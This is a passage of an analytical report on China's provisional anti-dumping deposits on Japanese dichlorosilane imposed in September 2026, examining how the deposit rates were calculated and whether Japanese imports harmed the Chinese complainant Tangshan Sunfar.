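# China's September 2026 anti-dumping deposits on a Japanese chipmaking gas, and Japan's protest

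## What China imposed and how an anti-dumping case works

On 7 September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce ruled provisionally that Japanese companies were dumping dichlorosilane (DCS), a gas that chip factories use to form thin films containing silicon, on the Chinese market. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, usually its price in the exporter's home market. Under the ministry's Announcement No. 37, importers of the Japanese gas have had to pay a deposit to Chinese customs since 8 September. The full text, in Xinhua's *商务部：初步认定原产于日本的二氯二氢硅存在倾销* (2026), sets the rates at 80.8% for Denal Silane and 99.2% for Shin-Etsu Chemical and all other Japanese companies. Japan's government protested on 8 September.

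Some of the news coverage is easy to misread. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* opened with "Chinese controls that will limit its exports", where "its" means Japan's, but a reader could think China had stopped selling something to Japan. Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026) ran the same Associated Press story but called the deposit a duty, so a reader could think China had already taxed the gas permanently.

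The charge applies to goods entering China, whereas an export control restricts what a government's own companies may sell abroad. China has also imposed export controls on Japanese firms, covering dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). The Associated Press mentioned those controls in the same story as the deposits, which probably adds to the confusion between the two. Stan (2026), in *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty*, clearly distinguished trade law from export control, though the headline again called the deposit a "duty". Stan also called the rate "close to prohibitive", which may prove true of its effect on sales, but a Chinese buyer who pays the deposit can still import the gas. For now the money is security, which customs holds during the investigation and may have to return.

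### The gas and its Japanese makers

DCS (SiH2Cl2) is a colourless, flammable and toxic gas at room temperature. It is used in chip factories and to make other silicon compounds. The announcement covers DCS at purities above 99%, but not the other products that share its Chinese customs code, 28539090.

Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane are the two Japanese producers with rates of their own. Denal Silane is both a subsidiary of the Japanese chemical company Denka and a joint venture with Air Liquide, the French industrial gas group, though some accounts mention only one of these. According to Denka's annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2026), Denka holds 51.0% of the votes and consolidates the company in its accounts, and the business began in October 1987 as a joint venture to make monosilane, a related gas. Air Liquide describes Denal as the joint venture of the two companies but does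 not give its own share.

Air Liquide's Japanese arm sells the gas that Denal Silane makes and answered the Chinese investigators alongside it. Two more Japanese companies, Sumitomo Seika Chemicals and Taiyo Nippon Sanso, registered to take part. Sumitomo Seika turned out to buy DCS from other producers and repackage it, so the Commerce Ministry did not calculate a separate rate for it. Taiyo Nippon Sanso is not listed among the companies that returned a questionnaire.

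### From complaint to preliminary ruling

China's anti-dumping rules are in the State Council's *国务院关于修改《中华人民共和国反倾销条例》的决定* (2004), which amended the Anti-Dumping Regulations and reprinted them in full. The ministry's 2026 ruling cites the same article numbers. Under the Regulations, China can impose a charge only if low-priced imports harm an industry in China. Most of the work in a case goes into establishing or contesting that the imports and the harm are connected.

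A case normally starts with a complaint from domestic producers. Its supporters must produce at least half the output of all producers that take a position on it, and at least a quarter of total Chinese output. The ministry then has 60 days to decide whether to investigate, and must notify the exporting country's government before it opens a case. In special circumstances, it may open a case without a complaint if it has enough evidence.

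Tangshan Sunfar Electronic Materials, a Chinese producer of the gas, filed the complaint in this case on 8 December 2025, according to *中华人民共和国商务部关于原产于日本的进口二氯二氢硅反倾销调查的初步裁定* (2026), the detailed ruling attached to the announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce. MLex's *China opens antidumping probe into Japanese dichlorosilane imports* (2026) instead named Tangshan Sunfar Silicon Industries as the applicant, but the ruling is the better authority on this point. The ministry opened the case on 7 January 2026, 30 days into the 60 it was allowed.

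The ministry examined sales from July 2024 to June 2025 for dumping, and the period from January 2022 to June 2025 for harm to Chinese producers. Companies had 20 days to register. On 2 February the ministry sent questionnaires to exporters, importers and domestic producers, asking the exporters for their sales and costs with supporting documents. In April officials spent two days at Tangshan Sunfar checking its figures, and in June they sent follow-up questions to Sumitomo Seika and the Air Liquide side.

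Air Liquide Japan asked on 7 May for a hearing before the preliminary ruling. Tangshan Sunfar argued that none was needed, and the ministry rejected the request on 26 May. It invited Air Liquide Japan to comment by other means and said it would consider a hearing after the preliminary ruling if necessary.

If a company answers badly or not at all, Article 21 of the Regulations says the ministry may decide on the facts it has and the "best information available". In practice that often means evidence from the complainant, who has an incentive to choose figures that show a large price gap. The ministry relied on such evidence for all of Shin-Etsu's rate and part of Denal Silane's.

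### The three findings

Before it can impose even a temporary charge, the ministry must find dumping, injury and a causal link between them.

To test for dumping, the ministry compares the product's normal value with its export price. Normal value normally comes from profitable sales of the same product in the exporter's home market. If no usable home price exists, the ministry may use the price of exports to a suitable third country, or add reasonable expenses and profit to production costs. The export price is normally what the buyer in China pays. If the buyer and seller are related companies, or the price is unreliable for some other reason, the ministry may work back from the price of the first resale to an independent customer, or construct a price on another reasonable basis. It then adjusts both prices to the same point in the chain of sale, here the factory gate, so that freight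 and similar costs do not distort the comparison.

The dumping margin is the gap between normal value and export price, expressed as a percentage of the import price. Suppose a producer charges 180 yuan for a quantity of gas at home and 100 yuan for the same quantity sold to China. The gap is 80 yuan, so the margin is 80%, ignoring freight. A margin of 99.2% amounts to a finding that the gas costs about twice as much in Japan as in China.

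Material injury is the harm to domestic producers that the ministry must show before it may charge duties. The Regulations also allow a case based on the threat of such harm, or on imports that hold back a new industry, but the DCS ruling is about harm that has already happened. Article 8 requires the ministry to examine the volume of the dumped imports, their effect on Chinese prices, and the condition of the domestic industry. Price effects include undercutting, where the imports sell for less than the domestic product, and depression, where they push the domestic product's price down. The DCS case depends on price depression, which a complainant can allege even where the imports cost more than the domestic product.

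To establish causation, the ministry must consider what else might have hurt the domestic producers, and it may not attribute that harm to the imports. A producer can lose money because its factory is new and underused, or because it built more capacity than the market needed, and neither would justify a duty.

### What an importer pays

Once it has made all three findings provisionally, the ministry may ask for a provisional deposit, which is money an importer pays to customs during the investigation. The Regulations cap the deposit at the provisional dumping margin. The ministry set every company's deposit at the cap, so the deposit rates and the margins in the ruling are identical.

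The formula in the announcement is:

deposit = (customs value × deposit rate) × (1 + import VAT rate)

Customs value is the value that customs assigns to the shipment, and import VAT is the value-added tax that China collects at the border. The announcement doesn't include a VAT rate, but China's standard rate for goods is 13%. At that rate, gas from Shin-Etsu with a customs value of 100 yuan requires a deposit of 100 × 0.992 × 1.13, or about 112 yuan. The same value of gas from Denal Silane requires 100 × 0.808 × 1.13, or about 91 yuan. The formula includes VAT because a final anti-dumping duty would itself be subject to VAT, and the deposit secures both the duty and the VAT on it.

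So an importer needs more cash than the headline rate alone would require. Someone buying 100 yuan of Shin-Etsu gas needs about 212 yuan, before the ordinary taxes on the shipment. Even an importer who expects a full refund has to finance that sum for months, and the Regulations don't provide for interest on it.

### Deadlines

The Regulations limit how long investigations and deposits may last. The table applies those limits to the DCS case.

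| Step | Limit in the Regulations | DCS case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the complaint | 60 days from filing | Filed 8 December 2025, case opened 7 January 2026 |
| Start of provisional measures | At least 60 days after opening | 8 September 2026 |
| End of the investigation | 12 months from opening, plus up to 6 in special circumstances | 7 January 2027, or at the latest 7 July 2027 |
| End of deposits | 4 months from their start, or up to 9 in special circumstances | About 7 January 2027, or at the latest about 7 June 2027 |
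| End of a final duty | 5 years, longer if a review finds dumping and injury likely to continue or recur | No final duty yet |

The ministry could have imposed deposits from early March. It waited until eight months into the investigation, so the normal four months of deposits end at the same time as the normal one-year investigation period.

If the ministry uses the full extension, its investigation could end a month after the last possible day for deposits. A final duty can apply retroactively to the period of the provisional measure, but there is no general power to apply it to a gap after that period. Gas that cleared customs during that month would probably escape both the deposit and the final duty, which gives the ministry a reason not to use all the time it has.

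Extensions are fairly common. *輸出入管理その他－貿易救済措置* (2025), a list of Chinese trade cases from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, includes a five-month extension for optical fibre preforms from Japan and the United States and a six-month one for phenol from Japan and four other sources.

### Duty or refund

Before the final ruling, the ministry must tell all known parties the essential facts it intends to rely on. The case can then end in several ways.

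If the ministry confirms dumping and injury, it may propose a final duty. The State Council's Tariff Commission then decides, and the duty must serve the public interest. Chinese chipmakers, which need the gas, could use that condition to argue against a duty. The importer pays the duty, at a rate no higher than the exporter's final dumping margin.

If the ministry finds actual material injury, the final duty may apply retroactively to shipments that came in under the provisional measure. The importer then owes nothing extra if the final rate is higher than the deposit rate, and gets the difference back if it is lower. For example, an importer of Shin-Etsu gas who deposited 99.2% and then faced a final duty of 60% would get back 39.2 percentage points, plus the VAT on that amount. If no duty follows, or if it does not apply retroactively, customs must return the whole deposit.

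An exporter can also try to settle the case by offering a price undertaking, a promise to raise its prices or stop exporting at dumped ones. The Regulations forbid the ministry to seek or accept such an offer before a preliminary finding of dumping and injury, so this option opened to the Japanese companies only on 7 September. The ministry cannot force an exporter to offer an undertaking. If it accepts one, it can suspend or end the investigation without imposing a duty.

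The ministry must close a case if the complainant withdraws, if there is insufficient evidence of dumping, injury or causation, if the dumping margin is under 2%, or if the volume of imports is negligible.

In JETRO's list, deposits have followed nearly every provisional finding of dumping and injury by the ministry. Large American cars in 2011 and European solar-grade polysilicon in 2014 were among the few exceptions. The September deposits on DCS are therefore ordinary practice, and we can infer little from them about the strength of this case. Deposits also do not always turn into duties. At least three investigations in the list closed without duties after importers had begun paying deposits: nylon yarn from Taiwan in 2005, then linerboard (a packaging paper) and a synthetic rubber in 2006. China refunded the deposits on the rubber, which came from the United States, South Korea and the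 Netherlands, according to JETRO. These cases are old, though, and a small share of the total.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

Interested parties had ten days from 7 September to send written comments on the preliminary ruling. In Xinhua's *China imposes provisional anti-dumping measures on Japanese dichlorosilane* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the investigation would continue and promised an "objective and fair final ruling". The confirmed record shows no hearing, extension or final ruling since then, but it goes no further than the second week of September. Unless the ministry has acted early, the deposits are still in force and the case has about a month left before its ordinary deadline of 7 January 2027.

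The lack of a confirmed extension is weak evidence that the ministry will finish on time. In four cases for which JETRO gives an extension date (Brazilian chicken, phenol, Australian barley and an Indian pharmaceutical ingredient), the ministry extended the investigation no more than five days before the one-year limit, and in the phenol case on the day of the limit.

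## Company records: how the rates of 99.2% and 80.8% were reached

The Commerce Ministry used prices from Tangshan Sunfar, the complainant, to calculate all three deposit rates. Its stated reason each time was that the Japanese side had not supplied certain documents, and the ruling is fairly specific about which ones.

| Company | Source of the normal value | Source of the export price | Deposit rate |
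|---|---|---|---|
| Shin-Etsu Chemical | Complainant | Complainant | 99.2% |
| Denal Silane, together with Air Liquide Japan | The companies' own profitable sales in Japan | Complainant | 80.8% |
| All other Japanese companies | Complainant | Complainant | 99.2% |

### What the ministry asked for and received

In the opening notice, the ministry told exporters that its questionnaire would ask for their own estimate of the dumping margin as well as their sales and costs. It also warned them that it could use the best information available if they withheld anything necessary. The ministry's questionnaire rules, *反倾销问卷调查规则* (2018), require companies to answer completely and accurately and attach evidence. Companies therefore need to support a list of sales with contracts and invoices, so that officials can check that the sales took place at the listed prices.

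Four companies in Japan answered the February questionnaires: Shin-Etsu, Sumitomo Seika, Air Liquide Japan and Denal Silane. In China, Tangshan Sunfar answered as the domestic producer, and two importers that share the name Chongyue also answered. Air Liquide Japan and Tangshan Sunfar both asked for more time and got it.

The Air Liquide side received another extension to answer the follow-up questions the ministry sent on 8 June. Two weeks later Tangshan Sunfar submitted an update to its data. The ministry's account of the procedure includes no further questions to Shin-Etsu and no visit to any company in Japan.

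When the ministry refused Air Liquide Japan a hearing in May, it said only that it had considered the parties' views and the evidence on file. The opening notice lists hearings among several methods the ministry may use, so the refusal was not irregular in itself. But the ministry did not publish the company's reasons for wanting a hearing, so we can't tell whether a hearing would have dealt with the export prices, which later did the company the most damage.

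### Shin-Etsu: export sales without documents

Shin-Etsu gave the ministry a record of its sales to China but attached no contracts, invoices, shipping papers or proof of payment. It gave no figures for sales in Japan or for costs.

The missing home sales were probably the bigger problem. Without them, the ministry could still have constructed a normal value from Shin-Etsu's cost figures, but the company had left those out as well. So even if the ministry had accepted every export price on the list, it would have needed outside evidence to compare those prices with.

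The ministry rejected Shin-Etsu's export prices as unsupported and based the whole margin on the complaint and Tangshan Sunfar's other evidence. In principle, it could have combined those prices with a normal value from the complainant. It did not disclose the prices, so outsiders cannot tell whether using them would have produced a lower rate.

The ministry seems to have made less effort to fill the gaps in Shin-Etsu's answers than it did with Air Liquide Japan, which it asked to explain a missing answer. It defended its treatment of Shin-Etsu by noting that it had warned companies about incomplete answers in the opening notice, the notice that came with the questionnaires and the questionnaire itself. Those warnings are a reasonable defence for using some substitute evidence, but they do not show that the evidence was accurate, and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how an authority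 may choose it.

### Denal Silane: the normal value

Denal Silane sells all its gas to Air Liquide Japan, which repackages some of it before reselling it. The ministry treated the two companies as a single seller, so it left the price between them out of the calculation.

The ministry based the normal value on Air Liquide Japan's sales in Japan, all to independent customers, after removing the company's resales of DCS from other producers. The remaining sales were more than 5% of the volume that the company sold to China, enough under the ministry's test to use home prices. This threshold is low, since a company that exports 100 tonnes to China passes if it sells six tonnes at home. The ministry did not publish the volumes, so the normal value might be based on a large amount of gas or very little.

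The ministry then checked whether those sales had covered their costs. It accepted Denal Silane's cost figures for making the gas, filling the containers, selling, administration and finance. It calculated Air Liquide Japan's repackaging cost from the answers to the June questions, and adjusted some of that company's finance costs because they were unrelated to its operations.

More than 20% of the home-market sales by volume were below cost, so the ministry excluded them and used the rest. The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement contains the same 20% threshold, on the reasoning that persistent loss-making sales are a poor guide to a normal price. But excluding a company's cheapest sales raises the average price, and therefore the dumping margin.

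The ministry used one average for all the gas because neither company had asked it to compare different types separately or had broken down its costs by type. Producers ship DCS in both large and small containers, and if Japanese customers bought more of their gas in small ones, part of the price difference might reflect packaging. The companies were in the best position to show this, but they supplied no documents to support the deduction they requested for packaging costs.

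### Denal Silane: the export price

All the gas that Air Liquide Japan exported to China during the investigation period went to a related company there, which repackaged it and sold it to Chinese customers.

The two companies are related, so the ministry did not rely on the price one charged the other. To work back from the affiliate's resale prices instead, it needed records of the affiliate's sales and of its expenses for importing, repackaging and reselling the gas, along with supporting documents.

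The ministry received only the list of sales, which Air Liquide Japan had included in its own answer. The affiliate filed no answer of its own, did not report its expenses and provided no documents. When the ministry asked why, Air Liquide Japan said the affiliate had been unable to complete a separate answer in time. The ministry did not accept this as a good reason and used Tangshan Sunfar's export price instead.

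That figure starts from the price of Japanese DCS on the Chinese market, less sea freight, insurance and costs inside Japan. The ministry considered this a factory-gate price and did not adjust it further. From the Japanese price, it deducted delivery to the customer and the cost of giving customers time to pay. It refused to deduct freight from Denal Silane to Air Liquide Japan, since gas for both markets is shipped that way. It also left packaging costs in both prices. There is a case for this last decision, because the complainant's figure was based on gas as Chinese customers buy it and so presumably included packaging too.

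Finally, the ministry divided the gap between the two weighted averages by the import price. For the import price, it accepted the company's CIF figures, which cover the goods, insurance and freight to the Chinese port. But all the exports went to the affiliate, so this was presumably the same related-party price that the ministry had just rejected as unreliable.

Dividing by the import price still has a practical justification. Customs applies the deposit rate to the value of the import, so a rate calculated this way collects roughly the right amount of money. But for any given gap, a lower price between the two related companies produces a higher percentage.

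### How the choice of prices moves a margin

Suppose a producer sells 100 kilograms of gas in Japan, 75 at 200 yuan per kilogram and 25 at 120 yuan, and each kilogram costs 150 yuan to make and sell. The average home price is 180 yuan, but a quarter of the gas sold at a loss. Because that is over the 20% threshold, the authority drops those sales, which raises the normal value from 180 to 200 yuan.

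According to the company's records, its export price at the factory gate is 130 yuan and its CIF import price is 140 yuan. The complainant puts the export price at 100 yuan. The formula is:

dumping margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ CIF import price

| Normal value | Company's export price (130 yuan) | Complainant's export price (100 yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| All home sales (180 yuan) | 35.7% | 57.1% |
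| Profitable home sales only (200 yuan) | 50.0% | 71.4% |

Dropping the loss-making sales adds about 14 percentage points to the margin, and switching to the complainant's export price adds about 21. Together, the two changes double the margin. The ministry made both changes in Denal Silane's case, but their actual effect on the company's margin is unknown.

The rate also depends on the import price. If the company had charged its Chinese affiliate so little that the CIF price was 120 yuan, the 100-yuan gap in the bottom right of the table would have been 83.3% of that price.

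Substitute evidence can lower an exporter's margin. If the complainant had put the export price at 150 yuan, the margin on profitable home sales would have fallen from 50% to 35.7%. But a complainant would be unlikely to choose that figure if it had a lower one.

### Sumitomo Seika and the other companies

Sumitomo Seika answered the original questionnaire and the further questions on time, but it got no rate of its own because the ministry did not count it as a producer. The company had equipment for repackaging DCS but no plant for making it.

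This has some logic, because producers with higher rates could send their gas to China through a dealer with a low rate of its own. Still, the outcome is harsh for a company whose answers the ministry did not criticise. The announcement names only Shin-Etsu and Denal Silane, so Sumitomo Seika's exports appear to fall in the remaining category, at 99.2%.

For that category the ministry again used the complaint and Tangshan Sunfar's evidence. It argued that everyone had a fair chance to take part, because it had notified the Japanese embassy on the day it opened the case, published the notice, allowed time for registration and put the questionnaire online. In its view, companies that still supplied nothing would have to accept a rate based on the best information available.

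Shin-Etsu's partial answer therefore did not lower its rate, which is the same as that of a company that ignored the investigation. Denal Silane and Air Liquide Japan supplied much more, including data on home sales and costs that the ministry largely accepted, and their rate is 18.4 percentage points lower. Authorities often use differences like this to encourage cooperation. The ministry never measured Shin-Etsu's own prices, so the 99.2% rate is not evidence that Shin-Etsu dumped more heavily than Denal Silane.

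### The complainant's prices

The ministry did not publish the normal values or export prices behind any of the three rates. Some of the complaint's figures appear in *卖的比中企贵，日本芯片材料为什么还被认定倾销？* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site that is openly sympathetic to the domestic producers. According to Huxiu, Tangshan Sunfar took the average 2024 price in Japan, $60.67 per kilogram, from a third-party market survey, and estimated an adjusted export price to China of $30.93 and a margin of 94.98%.

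The gap between the two prices is $29.74, or 94.98% of the import price, so the import price must be about $31.31. At the complaint's exchange rate this is 223 yuan, which is also the ministry's figure for what Chinese end customers paid for Japanese DCS in 2024. Tangshan Sunfar seems to have used the price to Chinese chip factories as the price at the port.

Normally the two would differ, because an importer pays for repackaging and delivery and wants a profit. Deducting those costs and the profit would lower the export price and raise the dumping margin, so this shortcut probably helped the Japanese companies. The home price, however, may be too high, which would raise the margin. According to Huxiu, the complainant used the average Japanese selling price without deductions, whereas the ministry let Denal Silane deduct delivery and credit costs. I don't expect either to explain most of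 a gap of nearly $30, but transporting a toxic, flammable gas is expensive and the actual costs are not public.

The ministry's 99.2% is slightly higher than the complaint's estimate. It covers a later period, July 2024 to June 2025, and Tangshan Sunfar updated its data in June 2026, which may explain the difference. A small change in price would be enough, since raising the Japanese price from $60.67 to about $62, with the other figures unchanged, produces a margin of 99.2%.

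Denal Silane's rate provides a rough check on the Japanese price, because its normal value came from its own records. If its export price and import price matched those in the complaint, a margin of 80.8% would imply a home price of about $56 per kilogram:

30.93 + (0.808 × 31.31) ≈ 56.2

The company's real import price is confidential and could be quite different. If it were $20, the implied home price would be about $47, and if it were $40, about $63. Even $47 is about 50% above the complaint's export price. This is the best support in the ruling for the claim that DCS is expensive in Japan, though the implied price leaves out Denal Silane's loss-making sales.

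There is no similar check on the Chinese price, which came from the complainant in every calculation. In January the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) cited the applicant's evidence that the price of Japanese DCS fell by 31% between 2022 and 2024. The price series in the September ruling shows the same fall. The ministry said it had compared the information it gathered and done a preliminary verification, but gave no details. The visit to Tangshan Sunfar on 15 and 16 April was meant to examine the state of the domestic industry and check what the company had submitted. Such a visit may confirm the factory's own sales, but it is a weak test of what other companies charge.

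The ministry could also have compared the complainant's figure with the companies' own submissions. Shin-Etsu had reported its export sales, Air Liquide Japan had reported its affiliate's resales, and the two importers had filed answers. An exporter's undocumented prices deserve some suspicion, but it would have been useful to know whether they were close to the complainant's figure. The ministry did not say, and it did not mention the importers' answers in its dumping findings.

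The ruling reasonably supports the view that Japanese DCS costs more in Japan than in China, but it gives little support for the exact percentages. If the complainant's Chinese price is too low, all three margins are too high.

### Why the documents are missing

The ruling includes an explanation from only one company, Air Liquide Japan, which said its affiliate had run out of time. The ministry did not state the original deadline in the ruling. In another case, on the plastic polyoxymethylene copolymer, the ministry's exporter questionnaire (2024) allowed 37 days. The same period from 2 February 2026 would have ended on 11 March, not including the extension Air Liquide Japan received.

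The Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, so a company in China probably lost a week or more of that time. That makes the explanation more plausible for the first deadline than for the second. The ministry raised the problem on 8 June, about four months after sending out the questionnaires, and the supplementary answer still lacked the information it needed. The affiliate may have had other reasons for not sharing its accounts, but there is no direct evidence of any.

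Shin-Etsu has given no known public explanation. *China Imposes Provisional Anti-Dumping Measures of Up to 99.2%* (Seo, 2026) draws on reports from the Japanese broadcaster NHK and the newspapers Nikkei and Asahi, but includes no comment from either producer.

One possible reason is that the business was too small to justify the work. By the ministry's figures, China imported about 293 tonnes of Japanese DCS in 2024 at 223 yuan per kilogram, or roughly 65 million yuan ($9 million) for all Japanese suppliers together. A full answer would have required Shin-Etsu to assemble a year of sales and costs and let Chinese officials check them.

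Confidentiality is another possible explanation. Companies can ask the ministry to keep information from competitors if they provide a public summary, but the ministry still sees everything. A company might be reluctant to show a foreign government how much it costs to make a specialised chip material, particularly one that the same government wants its own companies to produce. Both explanations are guesses. A company whose records would confirm the complaint would also be likely to give an unhelpful answer.

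The ministry described its decisions on the companies' data as provisional, so Denal Silane's rate could still change in the final ruling if Air Liquide's Chinese affiliate documents its resale prices and expenses and the ministry accepts the evidence this late. For its own rate to change, Shin-Etsu would have to supply data on its home sales and costs as well as the missing invoices.

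## Market figures: whether Japanese imports harmed the Chinese producer

The Commerce Ministry relied on the results of one company, Tangshan Sunfar, to show material injury to Chinese producers. The company's losses look real, but it is much less clear that Japanese prices caused them, because the company was trying to fill a plant that could make more than the whole Chinese market needed.

### The figures and their sources

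The annex to the ruling covers three full years and two half-years. At Tangshan Sunfar's request, the ministry published most of the company's figures only as indices or ranges. An index of 100 represents the company's 2022 level. For output, sales and losses, that level is the full-year total, so the half-year figures look low beside the full-year ones.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–June 2024 | Jan–June 2025 |
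|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand (tonnes) | 333.3 | 339.9 | 446.0 | 226.0 | 245.0 |
| Imports from Japan (tonnes) | 265.4 | 236.5 | 292.8 | 146.4 | 145.8 |
| Price of Japanese gas (yuan/kg) | 323 | 245 | 223 | 223 | 220 |
| Japanese market share | 79.6% | 69.6% | 65.6% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Tangshan Sunfar's market share | 0–5% | 7–12% | 10–15% | 10–15% | 13–18% |
| Its output (index) | 100 | 593 | 1,025 | 200 | 443 |
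| Its sales in China by volume (index) | 100 | 355 | 647 | 365 | 442 |
| Its price (index) | 100 | 95 | 87 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Its pre-tax loss (index) | 100 | 123 | 126 | 84 | 62 |

Customs statistics could not provide the import figures because DCS shares its customs code with other products. Tangshan Sunfar instead supplied import volumes and prices from a third-party industry body, which the ministry did not name. The ministry compared these with the Japanese companies' answers and preferred Tangshan Sunfar's figures. It considered the volumes in the Japanese companies' answers incomplete and had already rejected their prices as undocumented or as prices between related companies.

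The objection to the volumes is fair, since some Japanese suppliers never answered the questionnaire. But the ministry did not disclose how far the exporters' figures differed from the complainant's. It also gave no source for total Chinese demand, which it needed to calculate market shares. Tangshan Sunfar's figures came from its questionnaire answer, which officials checked on their April visit.

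东方财富网's *反倾销措施落地！多家A股公司手握这一化工品产能* (2026), a repost of a Shanghai Securities News article, printed Tangshan Sunfar's price index as if it were yuan per kilogram. A reader would conclude that Chinese DCS sold for 87 yuan per kilogram in 2024, well under half the Japanese price. The real price is confidential, but the ministry's figures set an upper limit on it.

The ministry found that the Chinese gas was always cheaper than the Japanese gas. Japanese gas cost 220 yuan in the first half of 2025, so Tangshan Sunfar's price must have been lower than that. Sunfar's price was then 91.5% of its 2022 level, which puts its 2022 price below about 240 yuan (220 ÷ 0.915). Japanese gas cost 323 yuan in 2022, at least a third more.

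### The ministry's argument

The ministry had only a weak case based on import volume. Imports from Japan rose 10% from 2022 to 2024, while the market grew 34%. MOFCOM said in January that they had risen overall in that period, and TrendForce's *China Opens Anti-Dumping Investigation into Key Chip Material Dichlorosilane from Japan* (2026) reported that they had "surged". Japanese suppliers held nearly 72% of the market on average over the three years, as the complaint claimed and TrendForce repeated, but their share fell in both 2023 and 2024.

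The Japanese gas was more expensive than the Chinese producer's throughout, so it did not undercut the Chinese price. The ministry instead relied on price depression, and its argument has four steps.

The ministry first found that Japanese and Chinese DCS compete. Shin-Etsu and the Air Liquide side had objected that the two products were hard to compare because their own gas was of higher quality, went into advanced chips and had passed customers' tests. The ministry replied that the companies had sent no documents about quality and had admitted they did not know how their customers' production turned out. It had evidence that several chipmakers bought from both Japanese and Chinese producers. It accepted that customers test their suppliers, but did not think this made the gases different products.

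The ministry also argued that suppliers with most of the market set the price that others have to follow. Japanese companies still had close to 60% of the market in early 2025.

The price of Japanese gas fell by 100 yuan, or 31%, between 2022 and 2024, while Tangshan Sunfar's price fell 13%. The ministry described the two declines as linked. Because the Japanese price fell further, the premium for Japanese gas shrank, and chipmakers could save less by choosing the Chinese product.

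The only direct evidence that the Japanese price affected the Chinese one comes from sales contracts and records of negotiations with several customers, which Tangshan Sunfar submitted. According to the ministry, these customers said they would not buy unless the company lowered its price with reference to the Japanese one. Tangshan Sunfar did so to keep its production line running and win some market share. Its revenue therefore grew more slowly than its sales volume, and it kept losing money.

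Huxiu called the Japanese price an "anchor" for everyone else's. This sensibly explains how a more expensive product can hold down the price of a cheaper one. A chipmaker might choose an unfamiliar supplier at 240 yuan when an established one charges 323, but want a lower price once the established one charges only 223.

The negotiation records are confidential, however, and the ministry did not say how many customers they cover, when the talks took place or how large the resulting discounts were. Its discussion of prices mentioned documents from several customers, but its discussion of causation referred to a large number of users who demanded quotes based on the Japanese price. Buyers also have an incentive to mention any rival price that helps them. If they quoted other Chinese producers' prices as well, part of the pressure on Tangshan Sunfar came from inside China, a possibility the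 ministry did not address.

### Whether the two prices moved together

Both prices fell over the full three years, as the ministry said, but the yearly declines did not always match. Japanese gas became 24% cheaper in 2023, while Tangshan Sunfar's price fell by under 5%. In 2024 each fell by about 9%. A delay could explain the 2023 difference, since existing contracts may have protected Tangshan Sunfar for some of that year.

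The half-year figures are harder to reconcile with a close link. The annex has no column for the second half of 2024, but subtracting the first half from the full year gives one. Tangshan Sunfar's revenue index was 564 for the year and 337 for the first half. Its average price in the second half was therefore:

(564 − 337) ÷ (647 − 365) = 227 ÷ 282 ≈ 0.805, or about 80 on the price index

| | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 (calculated) | First half of 2025 |
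|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Japanese gas (yuan/kg) | 223 | about 223 | 220 |
| Tangshan Sunfar's price (index) | 92.3 | about 80 | 91.5 |
| Its output (index) | 200 | 825 | 443 |
| Its sales in China by volume (index) | 365 | 282 | 442 |
| Its stocks at the end of the period (index) | 131 | 250 | 222 |

Tangshan Sunfar's price fell about 13% in the second half of 2024 and then rose about 14%, while the Japanese price hardly moved. The company's output quadrupled in the second half of 2024 while its sales in China fell, and its stocks nearly doubled. A producer with too much gas would probably cut its price whatever its competitors did.

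The dip could have a more innocent explanation, such as the company booking a full year's customer rebates in December or selling more gas in large containers at a lower price per kilogram. The ministry never had to explain it because it compared only full years and matching half-years. It described Tangshan Sunfar's price as falling continuously, but the price did not fall from each half-year to the next.

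The arrival of Chinese producers may also have helped bring prices down. Total Chinese output of DCS rose from 19 tonnes in 2022 to 98 tonnes in 2023. Japanese suppliers made their largest price cut in 2023, but sold 11% less gas in China that year. This looks a lot like established suppliers cutting prices to defend themselves against new competitors, though that motive would not make their exports any less dumped.

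### Who gained from the growth in demand

Chinese demand rose by about 113 tonnes between 2022 and 2024. Imports from Japan rose by 27 tonnes, so Japanese suppliers took about a quarter of the growth. In the first half of 2025, demand was 19 tonnes higher than a year earlier, and Japanese suppliers took none of that increase.

The market-share ranges for the different periods fit the same sales index only if Tangshan Sunfar sold between about 7.2 and 9.3 tonnes in China in 2022, which implies 47 to 60 tonnes in 2024. The company therefore took between 35% and 45% of the growth, more than all the Japanese suppliers together.

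Tangshan Sunfar's output, sales, revenue and labour productivity all rose strongly, and the ministry found no sign that the company had trouble raising money. The imports did not shut it out of the market, and the ministry did not claim that they had. These gains do not rule out injury, because a company can gain customers and still lose money on them. As evidence of material injury, the ministry relied on the company's losses, poor return on investment, growing stocks and idle capacity.

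It also mentioned unstable cash flow, but it seems to have misread its own data. Its conclusion described the company's operating cash flow as negative at the start of the period, while the annex shows that it was positive in 2022 and turned negative only in 2023.

### A plant larger than its market

Tangshan Sunfar is a wholly owned subsidiary of Tangshan Sunfar Silicon Industries, a chemical group listed in Shanghai. The group's annual report, 三孚股份's *2025年年度报告* (2026), lists capacity for 500 tonnes of electronic-grade DCS a year. China used 333 tonnes in 2022, so even if Tangshan Sunfar had supplied all of it, a third of its capacity would have gone unused. Demand was still below 500 tonnes in 2024.

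The plant was in operation by 2022, since the ministry counted its full capacity from that year. 国信证券 (2023), a note by the Chinese broker Guosen Securities, reported that the group had announced plans in February 2023 to spend 230 million yuan on a new plant for electronic-grade silicon tetrachloride, a related chemical, and on more filling equipment for its existing 500-tonne DCS project. Another broker's study from about the same time, *三氯氢硅龙头打造电子特气第二成长曲线*, also listed the DCS plant as in production.

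The company was involved with the gas even earlier, helping to draft China's 2020 national standard for electronic-grade DCS. So "start-up" here means finding customers for a finished plant, which can take years after the equipment first runs.

The ministry gave the plant's utilisation rate (output as a share of capacity) only as an index, with a range of 0–5% for 2022. It is possible to be more exact. Call the 2022 rate *u*. The index rose from 100 to 593 in 2023, so the rate for that year was 5.93*u*, an increase of 4.93*u*. The ministry put that increase at between 7 and 12 percentage points:

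7 ≤ 4.93*u* ≤ 12, so *u* is between 1.4% and 2.4%

Multiplying by 10.25, the index for 2024, gives a rate of roughly 15% to 25% for that year.

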